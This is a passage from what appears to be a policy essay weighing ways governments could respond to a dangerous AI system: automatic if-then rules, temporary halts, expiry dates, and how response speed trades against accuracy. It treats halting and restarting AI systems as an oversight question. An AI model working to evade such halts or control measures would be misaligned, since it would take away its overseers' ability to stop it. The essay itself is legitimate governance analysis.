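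The table also suggests that an if-then rule may be less useful than it sounds because, although it removes all the deliberation, officials still have to learn that the condition has been met and carry out a full policy. A halt can take effect sooner because it is simpler. An if-then rule that triggers only a halt would combine the speed of both and leave the lasting policy to be decided later.

Speed can make up for some loss of accuracy. In a 14-day window, an if-then rule that is right 60% of the time is worth about as much as officials who are right 70% of the time but take four days longer. In a 7-day window, the rule needs to be right only about 46% of the time to match the officials. But with only 7 days, both are worth much less than a policy already in force, even one chosen by guesswork. Shorter windows therefore strengthen the case for safeguards that apply before anything goes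 wrong.

Winter and Bullock don't strictly separate capacity from decisions either. Besides if-then commitments, they support rules that require companies to reduce risks but let them choose how. Such a rule specifies who must act but not which measure to take, while a ranked list does roughly the opposite. Both can be easier to change than a fixed ban if an agency can revise them without new legislation.

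A holding measure has a less obvious drawback, because it changes what happens if officials do nothing. A system that would have kept running while the government was undecided now stays off, and whoever wants to restart it has to prove that it is safe. An expiry date reverses this, since the system will restart unless officials renew the halt. Legislators who set the length of a halt are therefore also deciding whether a hesitant government risks keeping a safe system off or letting a dangerous one restart.
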